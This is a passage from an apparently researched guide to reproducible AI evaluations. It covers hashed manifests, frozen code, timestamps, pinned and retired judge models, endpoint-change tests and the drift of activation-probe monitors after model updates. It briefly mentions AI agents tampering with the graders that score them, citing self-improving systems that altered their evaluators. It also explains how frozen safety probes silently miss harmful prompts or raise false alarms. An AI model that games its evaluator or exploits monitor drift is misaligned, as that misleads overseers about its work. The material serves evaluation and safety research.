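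| items.json | 500 questions with reference answers | 19e5d7c0 |
| probe.json | Layer number, w = (2, −1), b = −0.2 | c3a2618f |
| threshold.json | T = 0.4 | 50fb94d1 |

The team can also hash the manifest itself. That single hash covers all five files, because a change to any of them changes its line in the manifest. The hash is short enough to print in a paper or copy into every result.

Now a colleague opens threshold.json, changes nothing and saves it. The editor spreads the contents over three lines:

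| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `{"T": 0.4}` | `{`<br>`  "T": 0.4`<br>`}` |

The program still reads a threshold of 0.4, so the probe flags the same answers as before. But the hash is different, so the analysis stops, just as it would have if the colleague had changed T to 0.6. The hash doesn't show which edit was made, because a small edit changes it as thoroughly as a large one.

People who see false alarms every week may start updating the manifest without checking what changed. Jhang ran some of the models through a command-line agent and at first hashed the agent's whole settings file. The run kept stopping because other software edited unrelated entries in that file, so Jhang narrowed the hash to the permission settings, which could affect the experiment. A separate check compared the agent's version number before and after every call. This check proved useful when the agent updated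 itself in the middle of a trial run, and Jhang discarded the run and started again.

A canonical format, which always writes the same content as the same bytes, avoids many false alarms. For a JSON file, the rules might sort the entries alphabetically, remove optional spaces and write every number in its shortest form, so that 0.40 becomes 0.4. The program loads the file, rewrites its contents by these rules and hashes the result. Both versions of threshold.json become `{"T":0.4}` and have the same hash, while a threshold of 0.6 still gives a different one. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard, sets out such rules in full.

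This is safe only where the program ignores spacing. The judge receives the rubric with every space and line break in place, so the team should hash that file exactly as it is. Alderete and colleagues tested their classifiers on eight versions of each prompt that differed only in spacing and quotation marks. The advantage of one training method over another ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points across the versions for one type of classifier, and from 2.0 to 2.2 for another. Spacing in parser.py can matter too, because indentation in Python determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition.

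Model replies can need the same treatment as files. Some models write special space characters that look normal on screen but cause parsing errors. Jhang replaced them with ordinary spaces before parsing, which changed 501 of 1,400 records from gpt-oss-120b. Seven of those records could not be parsed without the replacement. Such a rule is part of the instrument, and Jhang set it before running any of the study's items on the models concerned.

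### Stopping and rescoring

The check at the start of the analysis should end the run with an error, because people overlook warnings. Xu and Chen kept a file of questions to exclude from every analysis because their answers could have leaked. The file was missing from their rented computer, so their program stopped before reading any results. They copied the file over, checked its hash and started again. If the program had continued, those questions could have entered the results unnoticed.

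An AI agent that writes the analysis code must not be able to edit the grader, because it could otherwise raise a score by changing the marking. Xu and Chen cite studies in which self-improving systems tampered with their evaluators.

Scores can change even when the files don't, because the parser depends on a programming language and libraries that other people update, and new analysis code might pass it the answers in a different form. The team therefore also rescores stored outputs. If a code change affects a fraction p of all scores, a random sample of n outputs will miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a change that affects 1% of scores, a sample of 50 outputs misses it 61% of the time and a sample of 300 misses it 5% of the time. Running a parser takes almost no compute, so a team might as well use a small sample for day-to-day checks and rescore everything before it publishes.

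The small set should also contain awkward cases, such as replies with several numbers or none, replies cut off by the token limit, and probe scores on either side of the threshold. A set of replies like "The answer is 18" would have given the same scores under Verma's best and worst parsers.

Parsed grades and pass-or-fail verdicts should match exactly before and after a code change. Raw probe scores may differ in the last decimal places on another processor, so the team should choose a tolerance beforehand. To test the code that handles a judge's replies, the team should run the stored replies through the parser again. Calling the judge again would test the judge as well as the code, and nobody outside the company can hash a hosted judge's weights to check that they are unchanged. Even with the same weights and identical requests, Xu and Chen found that about 58% of one model's replies had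 at least one different token on a different graphics card, although accuracy moved by at most one percentage point.

Xu and Chen applied a similar test to the requests. After a freeze, they allowed a code change only if it left the requests, the parsing, the scoring and the order of calls the same. They also required a dry run to reproduce the "render hashes", which are hashes of the exact text sent to the model for each question. Render hashes can detect a change that file hashes miss, such as new code that fills in an unchanged prompt template differently.

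### Was it the file used, and was it any good?

A matching hash shows that a file has the same bytes as one hashed earlier, but not that the program used that file. A team could hash the rubric in one folder while the program loads an old copy from another. To rule this out, the program has to hash what it has loaded and write the result into each record. Alderete and colleagues have 437 such records, each with the code version, a fingerprint of the installed software and a hash of the experiment's settings. Their program also recorded which parts of a model the training method was actually attached to, because a misspelt name in the settings could leave some parts out without causing an error.

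Jhang hashed the plan, the sampling, the prompts, the parser, the program that runs the models and the materials into one "experiment fingerprint". Any change to these produces a new fingerprint and requires a fresh run on the development set, a small set of items kept apart from the main study. A second, later freeze also covers the analysis program, so Jhang could correct the analysis code between the two freezes without changing the instrument.

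Following the rule meant repeating work. Running several calls in parallel left the questions and scoring unchanged but altered the fingerprint, so Jhang repeated the development set. A later rule about failed connections changed the fingerprint after the main study had begun, so Jhang reran the main data for the affected model and discarded the earlier results. Every result for a given model therefore comes from one version of the instrument.

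Freezing the analysis code after the instrument also creates a risk that researchers will see results while they can still change the code. While extending the study to four more models, Jhang tested the unfrozen analysis program on real data from three of them and saw estimates of the results. Jhang disclosed the only later change, a correction to how the program counted missing items. A team can avoid this risk by testing the code on invented or shuffled scores instead.

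Freezing also preserves mistakes. Alderete and colleagues recorded 26 corrections to nine of their plans. They also found that a settings file had left most of a new layer in one classifier untrained, so they had to rerun that part of the experiment. Xu and Chen studied the problem by inserting known defects into an evaluation, one at a time, and repeating the evaluation on new questions. In 9 of 20 usable cases, the defect distorted the result by more than five points and did so again by a similar amount on the new questions, which shows that a stable result can still be wrong. The design of the test largely determined the size of the distortion in seven of those nine cases, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere.

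Two frozen files can contradict each other. Xu and Chen's plan for their third study called for a warning flag on any automated search that had accepted no new candidate, but their frozen code raised the flag when a search ended by choosing its starting point. The code flagged four of 16 searches, although none of the 16 met the plan's definition. No conclusion depended on the flag, but checking the hashes could not have exposed the mismatch.

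Alderete and colleagues froze two of their plans with the words "Draft, not frozen" still at the top. They had mistakenly computed the hashes before deleting that line. Deleting it afterwards would have changed the hashes, so they left it there. They wrote later corrections in separate documents for the same reason. It is easier to keep a file's status outside the file, for example in the manifest.

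### Proving the date

Ding and colleagues publish the hashes of 15 planning documents. They claim only that the hashes "establish document integrity", meaning a reader can check that nobody has edited a document since its author hashed it. The evidence that each plan came before its data is weaker, because it rests on dates in the documents' headers, and anyone can type a date there. Thirteen of the documents carry a lock date between 23 and 29 April 2026, and the other two are dated drafts that still await a signature.

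Version-control software does not prove when a plan was frozen. Git, the most common program, takes the date of each saved version from the author's own computer, and the author of a private repository can rewrite its history. Xu and Chen report that they froze their first study at 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026, but they state that the times for their first three studies exist only in a private repository, without an independent timestamp. Jhang also hashed the analysis plan without depositing it in a public registry. Nothing here suggests that anyone backdated a plan, but readers have to take the order of events on trust.

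A public registry replaces that trust with a third party's record. Xu and Chen registered their fourth study at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026 on the Open Science Framework, a website that keeps a copy of each research plan and records when it was registered. Authors can hide the plan for a while, as Xu and Chen did until they published.

A team can get a trusted timestamp without revealing its plan. It sends only the plan's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. Anyone can check the signature with the authority's public key. Since nobody could have computed the hash without the plan, the plan must have existed by the signed time.

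A timestamp shows that the plan existed by a certain date, but the team might already have had its results by then. It could also have timestamped twenty plans with different predictions and later revealed only the one that came true. A public registry makes this harder if it eventually shows every plan a researcher has registered. To show that the results came after the plan, they must depend on something that did not exist when the plan was timestamped. Xu and Chen point to a study by Thomas and colleagues that tested its predictions on the first eligible model released after the plan. Outsiders could not have run that model before its release.

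### A missing list of hashes

The registered plan for Xu and Chen's fourth study required them to compute and log the render hashes before the first call of the replication stage. Their code had no step that did this. It prepared the requests for each evaluation just before sending them, and saved the hashes on the rented computer. Xu and Chen noted the change in advance in an addendum, but did not record it as a deviation.

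After the researchers had seen all the results, a review by Codex, an AI coding tool, found that this was a deviation under their own rules and that any deviation made every result in the study merely descriptive. They accepted the finding and reran the frozen analysis with the deviation recorded. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but the 5 of 12 claims that had met their criteria lost that status.

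The penalty looks severe because the fault probably changed nothing. The program had saved every request and its hash before sending it, and even a list logged on time would have gone into a private repository. But readers could not tell whether the authors had adjusted the requests after seeing early answers, and the rule existed so that readers would not have to judge. The fault would also have been easy to prevent, because a program can prepare and hash every request without calling a model, and can block the first call until the list exists. Whether a registered plan should allow milder penalties is mainly a question about amendments.

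### Committing to a private test set

The owner of a benchmark may keep its items secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Outsiders then cannot check whether the owner altered the items after seeing some scores. The owner can publish a hash now and the items later, but the hash does not keep the contents secret if people can guess them. An answer key for ten four-option questions has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible versions. A laptop can hash them all in about a second and find the key by comparing the results with the published hash.

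A salt solves this. It is a long random string r, say 32 bytes, which the owner joins to the file before hashing:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ file)

The owner publishes c, which cryptographers call a commitment, and keeps the salt r and the file secret. Anyone trying to guess the file would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. Later the owner reveals r and the file, and anyone can recompute c. The owner cannot substitute another file, because that would require finding a second input with the same hash. If each item has its own salt and commitment, the owner can reveal a few disputed items and keep the rest secret.

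Documents that will be redacted also need a salt before they are hashed. For anonymous review, Ding and colleagues replaced the author line in six of their 15 plans with a placeholder, but published the hashes of the originals. The six edited copies therefore failed the hash check, while the other nine passed. A reviewer could have replaced the placeholder with likely names and hashed each version until one matched. A salt would have prevented this. Alderete and colleagues also removed some lines from their plans before release, but they list the hashes from before and after the removal, along with every changed line, so readers can at least see where the two versions differ.

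An ordinary hash is enough for material that nobody could guess. Jhang withheld the raw logs of the models' sessions because they contain private file locations and conversation identifiers, but recorded a hash of each log with the results. If someone disputes a result, Jhang can show them the log, and they can use the hash to check that it is the original. A commitment to a test set likewise proves nothing until the owner reveals the set, so the owner should announce from the start when that will happen.

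## Does pinning a grader's version keep it fixed?

A team can hash its rubric and parser, but not the weights of a judge model hosted by a provider. Instead, teams usually pin the judge to a named version and set its temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token. Pinning protects a study from the large score shifts that a new judge version can cause. However, a pinned judge may still give different verdicts on the same text, and the provider can withdraw it.

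### Aliases, snapshots and open weights

An alias is a model name without a date, such as gpt-4o. The provider can change which version it points to at any time. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier therefore could not tell whether their findings still applied.

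A snapshot has a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and the provider presents it as a fixed version. The provider can still change the software and hardware that run it, or the safety filters around it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) warns that the provider might even modify the model itself to block new jailbreaks.

With open weights, a team can download the model files and identify them by a revision hash. Any remaining differences in results come from how the team runs the model, and these can be large, as the 16.6-point spread between inference engines showed. The team can remove most of them by also fixing the software and the type of graphics card (GPU).

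| What the team fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|
| An alias | The model version, and everything in the rows below |
| A dated snapshot | Serving software, hardware, added instructions and filters, availability |
| Open weights at a revision hash | Inference engine, numerical precision, GPU type, batch size |
| Open weights, software and hardware | Batch size, unless the software compensates for it |

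Ristea and Mavroudis tested how much a dated model name keeps fixed. They relied on the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI used to return with each reply, a code for the configuration that had produced it. Over two months in 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, using one prompt, one account and temperature 0. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223, and the dated snapshot it pointed to returned 163.

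OpenAI does not publish the exact meaning of these codes, so a new code doesn't prove that the weights changed or that any grade would have changed. But the experiment shows that one dated name can cover many serving configurations. OpenAI has since deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface, so researchers can't rely on it to detect changes.

### Ten runs of the same judge

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated at temperature 0. Four judges compared the answers of ten models with fixed reference answers, and each judge repeated every comparison ten times. The prompts came from two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). Ayyagari stored all the answers beforehand, so only the judging could vary. The flip rate is the share of pairs of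 runs that gave different verdicts on the same comparison, averaged over all comparisons.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (principal judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run stopped early |

Sonnet 4.5 flipped its verdict about 40 times as often as Haiku 4.5 on both benchmarks. The flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, a given pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

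Even so, Gemini put the same model first in every run, and its top three and top five also contained the same models each time. Flips in opposite directions largely cancel when a benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts. To see by how much, suppose the judge prefers a model's answer to a given prompt with probability p. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. If the flips are independent and there are no ties, an average flip rate f over n prompts gives the model's win rate a standard deviation of

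√(f / 2n)

For Gemini on Arena-Hard, this is √(0.0494/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The gap between two models then has a standard deviation of about one point, so models five points apart will almost never swap places, while nearly tied models will swap often. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick won 39.6% of its comparisons and Llama 3.3 won 39.3%. The formula predicts a change of order in roughly a third of runs, and they changed order in four out of ten.

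The other judges' rankings were less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five changed in 53%. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Haiku hardly ever flipped a verdict, but its top five still changed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

A perfectly consistent judge would not settle close rankings either, because the prompts are only a sample. When Ayyagari accounted for the choice of prompts, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were statistically indistinguishable. The number stayed at six when Ayyagari also accounted for variation between runs.

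Despite the paper's title, Ayyagari called the judges by platform aliases rather than dated snapshots. Each judge's reported version stayed the same, but the serving system could still have changed. The study measured the flips but didn't isolate their causes. Ayyagari also left caching on, which lets a platform return a stored reply instead of running the model again. Caching hides flips, so the true rates may be higher, and some of the 40-fold range could come from differences in caching. All four judges ran on one Google cloud platform, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

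### Temperature in safety grading

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its grader without specifying a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. For some items near the pass mark, the grader's verdicts disagreed up to about 50% of the time over 20 runs.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even when Tamba restricted the model to its single most probable token at each step. Seven borderline items can't show how often verdicts change across a whole test. But a developer may decide whether to deploy a model based on a pass or fail in a safety evaluation, so even a few unstable verdicts can matter.

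Lowering the temperature still makes judges much more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, however, models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept only the default temperature, and the October 2026 version of the interface removes the setting for every model. A team that uses one of these models as a judge has to measure the variation by repeating calls. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and Tamba wants evaluation software to report grader disagreement alongside the scores.

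### Why temperature 0 isn't deterministic

A language model adds up long lists of numbers, and computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 both times, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in random orders produces 102 different totals.

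Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the order changes mainly because the number of requests on a server varies. A server processes requests in batches, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the GPU divides up its sums. A judge may therefore calculate slightly different numbers for the same essay when the server is busy and when it is quiet. Many people assume the main cause is that a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times, but the lab points out that a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results every time.

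Rounding differences usually have no visible effect. But if two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one the model writes, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem worst in reasoning models, where small early differences can lead to quite different chains of thought. A judge that writes a long justification before its verdict probably has the same problem.

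The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs, called kernels, for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in which the order can change. These "batch-invariant" kernels can be slower because they can't always use the fastest method for each batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, a widely used inference engine.

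Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same results on different hardware or software versions. Xu and Chen used them in vLLM, another inference engine. When they reran one model on the same kind of GPU, all 799 answers on one test received the same label and mark as before. In their other comparison, which used a different GPU, 58% of replies changed despite the batch-invariant mode.

Nobody has shown how much of the flipping in Ayyagari's study came from batching. Ayyagari lists batching as one possible cause, along with differences between the provider's machines and mixture-of-experts routing. In this kind of routing, a model sends each token to a few of its specialised parts, and the choice of parts can depend on other requests in the batch.

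A deterministic judge isn't necessarily more accurate. It gives the same verdict on a close call every time, even if running it on a different GPU would have changed the verdict. Repeated runs of a variable judge show which verdicts are close. With a deterministic judge, a team can get similar information by rewording the prompt or swapping the order of the answers.

### When the provider withdraws the judge

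In Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, Claude Sonnet 4 scored all the Portuguese essays on Amazon's Bedrock platform but became unavailable as a "legacy" model before it could score the English ones. Sunkavalli had registered a rule against replacing judges that became unavailable, so the study has no English scores from it. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro snapshot, but the platform hosting the snapshot withdrew it during the study, so Ayyagari had to drop the comparison.

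Both judges had successors, but switching to a successor changes the instrument. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model ends researchers' access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It retired Sonnet 4 from its own platforms on 15 June 2026 and Sonnet 4.5, another of Ayyagari's judges, on 30 November. Bedrock and Google's service set their own dates, so a model may be retired on one platform before another.

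OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and its reasoning model o3 on 11 December 2026, followed by GPT-4.1 and the last GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. Going by the dates in their names, Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months and the older of these GPT-4o snapshots will have lasted 29. A pinned grader could easily be shut down before a two-year study ends.

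OpenAI has already shut down the original default judges of several well-known benchmarks. The shutdown dates below come from its schedules, including the list of older models in *Deprecations*.

| Benchmark | Original default judge | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| MT-Bench | gpt-4 | 23 October 2026 |
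| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI also listed gpt-4-1106-preview for shutdown in October, but a developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it had already become unavailable in March. The models that wrote the reference answers for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard have been retired, but the answers are stored as text, so people can still run both benchmarks with another judge. But they can't use the original judge to add a new model to the old rankings.

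Retirement can affect other parts of the instrument too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform and the prompts that customers store on its servers for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so a team that kept its rubric only there would have to move it. Access to a retired model may continue or return, but that possibility is not a firm basis for planning a study. Anthropic has promised to preserve its retired models' weights and hopes to make past models available again, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a retired model in some cases.

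### Checking that the endpoint still serves the same model

An identity canary is a fixed input that a team sends to a model at intervals to check that it still behaves as before. Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. Sonnet 4 failed all 12 checks when Bedrock stopped accepting requests for the model. That failure was easy to notice without canaries, which are mainly meant to detect changes in a model that still answers.

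Ordinary variation makes such a change harder to recognise. If a judge changes 5% of its scores on a repeat run, it has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of changing at least one of 12 canary scores. The team therefore needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed, and test whether the new variation is larger.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) describes a two-sample test for whether an endpoint is serving the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both and checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose the trusted copy passes a borderline answer in 60 of 100 calls and the endpoint passes it in 40. If the two were the same model, a gap at least that large would occur in only about 1 in 200 comparisons. Gao and colleagues released a million replies from five models, including compressed and watermarked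 versions, for developing such tests.

For a closed model there is no trusted copy outside the provider, so a team can only compare today's replies with those it collected earlier. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this with a fixed set of prompts. It converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares the two periods using a statistic based on energy distance:

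D = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are random replies from the earlier period, Y and Y′ are random replies from the later one, and E means the average. D is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as replies from different periods get further apart relative to replies from the same period.

Detecting a small model change with ordinary prompts can take many calls. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens. A tiny change in the model can noticeably shift how often each token comes first. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that also uses only the output text. But each endpoint needs its own border inputs, and a team may have to find new ones after a change.

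Token probabilities are more informative than text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used them to detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities on request.

A sensitive test can also raise an alarm when a provider has only changed its hardware. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore designed a test that allows for the many legitimate ways of serving one model. It kept to its intended false-alarm rate on all 26 honest endpoints tested, and could detect substitution of 10% with a few hundred requests, which cost only cents.

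None of these tests can identify the cause of a change. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) explains that replies alone can't show whether the weights, numerical precision or serving software changed, or whether the change was intentional. A change on border inputs also might not affect the grades, so after an alarm the team should have the judge rescore stored answers to check whether its grading has changed.

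A provider that recognises the test prompts could also tune a new model to answer them like the old one. For a stronger guarantee, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that the provider run the model inside secure hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the exact configuration. The provider would have to cooperate, and the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale does not yet exist.

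### Open-weight judges or stronger hosted ones?

The main advantage of an open-weight judge is that nobody can withdraw a team's saved copy. Other researchers can also run the same files years later, though they may need the same kind of GPU to reproduce every verdict. In exchange, the team must provide the hardware, maintain old software and, often, accept a less capable judge.

The loss of quality depends on the task. On Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, the three open-weight judges correlated with the human scores about as well as the closed ones, but Mistral 3.2 could barely tell research proposals apart.

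A team should compare hosted and open-weight judges with human labels on its own material. If they are about equally accurate, the open-weight judge is the better choice for any study that will last more than a year. If the hosted judge is clearly better, as it may be for expert-level work, the team can score everything within a short period, run the judge several times and save its full replies. Having an open-weight judge score the same outputs also helps, because when the hosted judge disappears, the team will still have a working judge whose scores can be compared with the old ones.

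## Does a frozen probe still work after the model beneath it is updated?

A team can keep a linear probe for as long as it likes, unlike a judge that a provider can retire. The probe's weights w, constant b and threshold T fit in a small file that the team can hash and store. But the probe computes its score, s = w·h + b, from a language model's activations h, which change when a developer updates the model.

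The example probe in the manifest had w = (2, −1), b = −0.2 and T = 0.4. Suppose a harmless prompt produces activations of (0.4, 0.3) in the old model. Its score is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the probe doesn't flag it. If the same prompt produces (0.5, 0.3) in the updated model, the score is 0.5 and the probe wrongly flags it. The instrument has drifted because the model's activations changed, even though the probe file's hash still matches.

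Evaluators can avoid this by having the probe read transcripts through a separate, fixed model, as *AgentDecept* does with GLM-4.7-Flash. That doesn't work if the probe is supposed to monitor the updated model's own internal state, because the update then changes both the object of study and part of the instrument. Evaluators can still distinguish these two changes when the probe detects harmful prompts, since an update doesn't affect whether a stored prompt is harmful. This is harder with a deception probe because the updated model may really deceive more often, so they need new labels for its replies.

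In 2026, several research groups tested frozen probes on updated models. The probes often still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but their thresholds could produce many more false alarms or missed harmful prompts than intended.

### Keep, reset, realign or refit

After an update, a team can keep the probe as it is or change it in one of three ways.

| Option | What changes | What the team needs | Question it answers |
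|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the frozen probe | Nothing | Nothing | Does the probe still work as deployed? |
| Reset the threshold (recalibrate) | T | Known benign texts, run through the new model | How much does the probe catch at its old false-positive rate? |
| Realign the inputs | A map applied to h before the probe | Unlabelled texts, run through both models | Can the old w and b still separate the classes once the activations are mapped back? |
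| Refit the probe | w, b and usually T | Labelled texts, run through the new model | Can any linear probe separate the classes in the new model? |

To realign a probe, researchers run the same texts through the old and updated models and fit a matrix A that maps each new activation h′ close to the old activation h. The score is then w·(Ah′) + b, where w and b are the probe's original weights and bias. The texts don't need labels because A only has to match activations.

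Each of the three changes creates a new version of the instrument, but refitting changes it most. The new w may rely on a different cue from the old one, and a score of 0.5 on the new probe can't be directly compared with 0.5 on the old. Comparing the old probe on the old model with a refitted probe on the new model changes both the instrument and the object, like comparing diagonally opposite cells in the example of the two judges. A refitted probe with an AUROC of 0.95 is good evidence that the new model still represents the distinction, but the deployed probe may no longer detect it.

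### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) compared the effects of two common kinds of update, quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further. Duan used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

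Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Combining these with 12 updates, six layers and five versions of each probe gave 2,880 combinations. Duan completed only 2,520 because some quantised versions of Gemma weren't available.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Before the full run, Duan fixed three criteria:

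- A probe is eligible if its AUROC on the old model is at least 0.75.
- It has a big drop if the update lowers its AUROC by 0.05 or more.
- It has failed operationally if its AUROC after the update is below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | Operational failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
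| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Duan suggests that quantisation does little damage because its designers try to preserve the model's behaviour, which also tends to preserve its activations. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. The task also made a large difference. Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cells, compared with 8% for probes that detect prompts the model should refuse. The thousands of cells come from two models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others.

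The information usually survived even where the probe failed. In 42 cells, Duan refitted the probe on the updated model and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate grid of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would need to gain only a little over 0.01. The actual recoveries were well above this minimum. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

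AUROC can understate a loss at the strict thresholds that monitors use. For the high-stakes probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. The 12-point figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate corresponds to only one or two false positives. It also applies only if someone has adjusted the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1% on the new model.

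### The same ranking at a different operating point

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public models of up to nine billion parameters to detect harmful prompts, and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's successor. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset, for a total of 18 update-dataset pairs.

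They say a probe "fails closed" if an update at least doubles its false-positive rate, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. Ten cells failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed within these limits. In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells. None of these probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

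| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | 3.1 times | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 times | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 times | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

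Shire and Kim calculated the first figure, 17.4, by averaging the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs from 15.12/1.01, which is about 15.

AUROC misses these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of T = 2.326 flags 1% of the benign prompts and 37% of the harmful ones. Now an update adds 0.5 to every score. The false-positive rate becomes

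1 − Φ(2.326 − 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.826) ≈ 3.4%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The probe now catches 57% of the harmful prompts. AUROC is 0.921 both before and after, because each harmful prompt still outscores exactly the same benign prompts. The OLMo-2 update produced almost the same pattern. If the update had subtracted 0.5 instead, the false-positive rate would have fallen to 0.24% and detection to 20%, again with no change in AUROC.

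A wider spread has a similar effect. Multiplying every score by 1.3 preserves their order but raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.7%.

A drifting threshold could easily mislead a study of how people use a model. If researchers tracked the share of ordinary prompts that the probe flagged, the Mistral update would look like a fifteenfold rise in harmful requests. The jump in detection from 40% to 79% could also be mistaken for an improvement in the probe. But when Shire and Kim reset the threshold to restore the 1% rate, the probe's detection rate was 35%, slightly lower than before the update.

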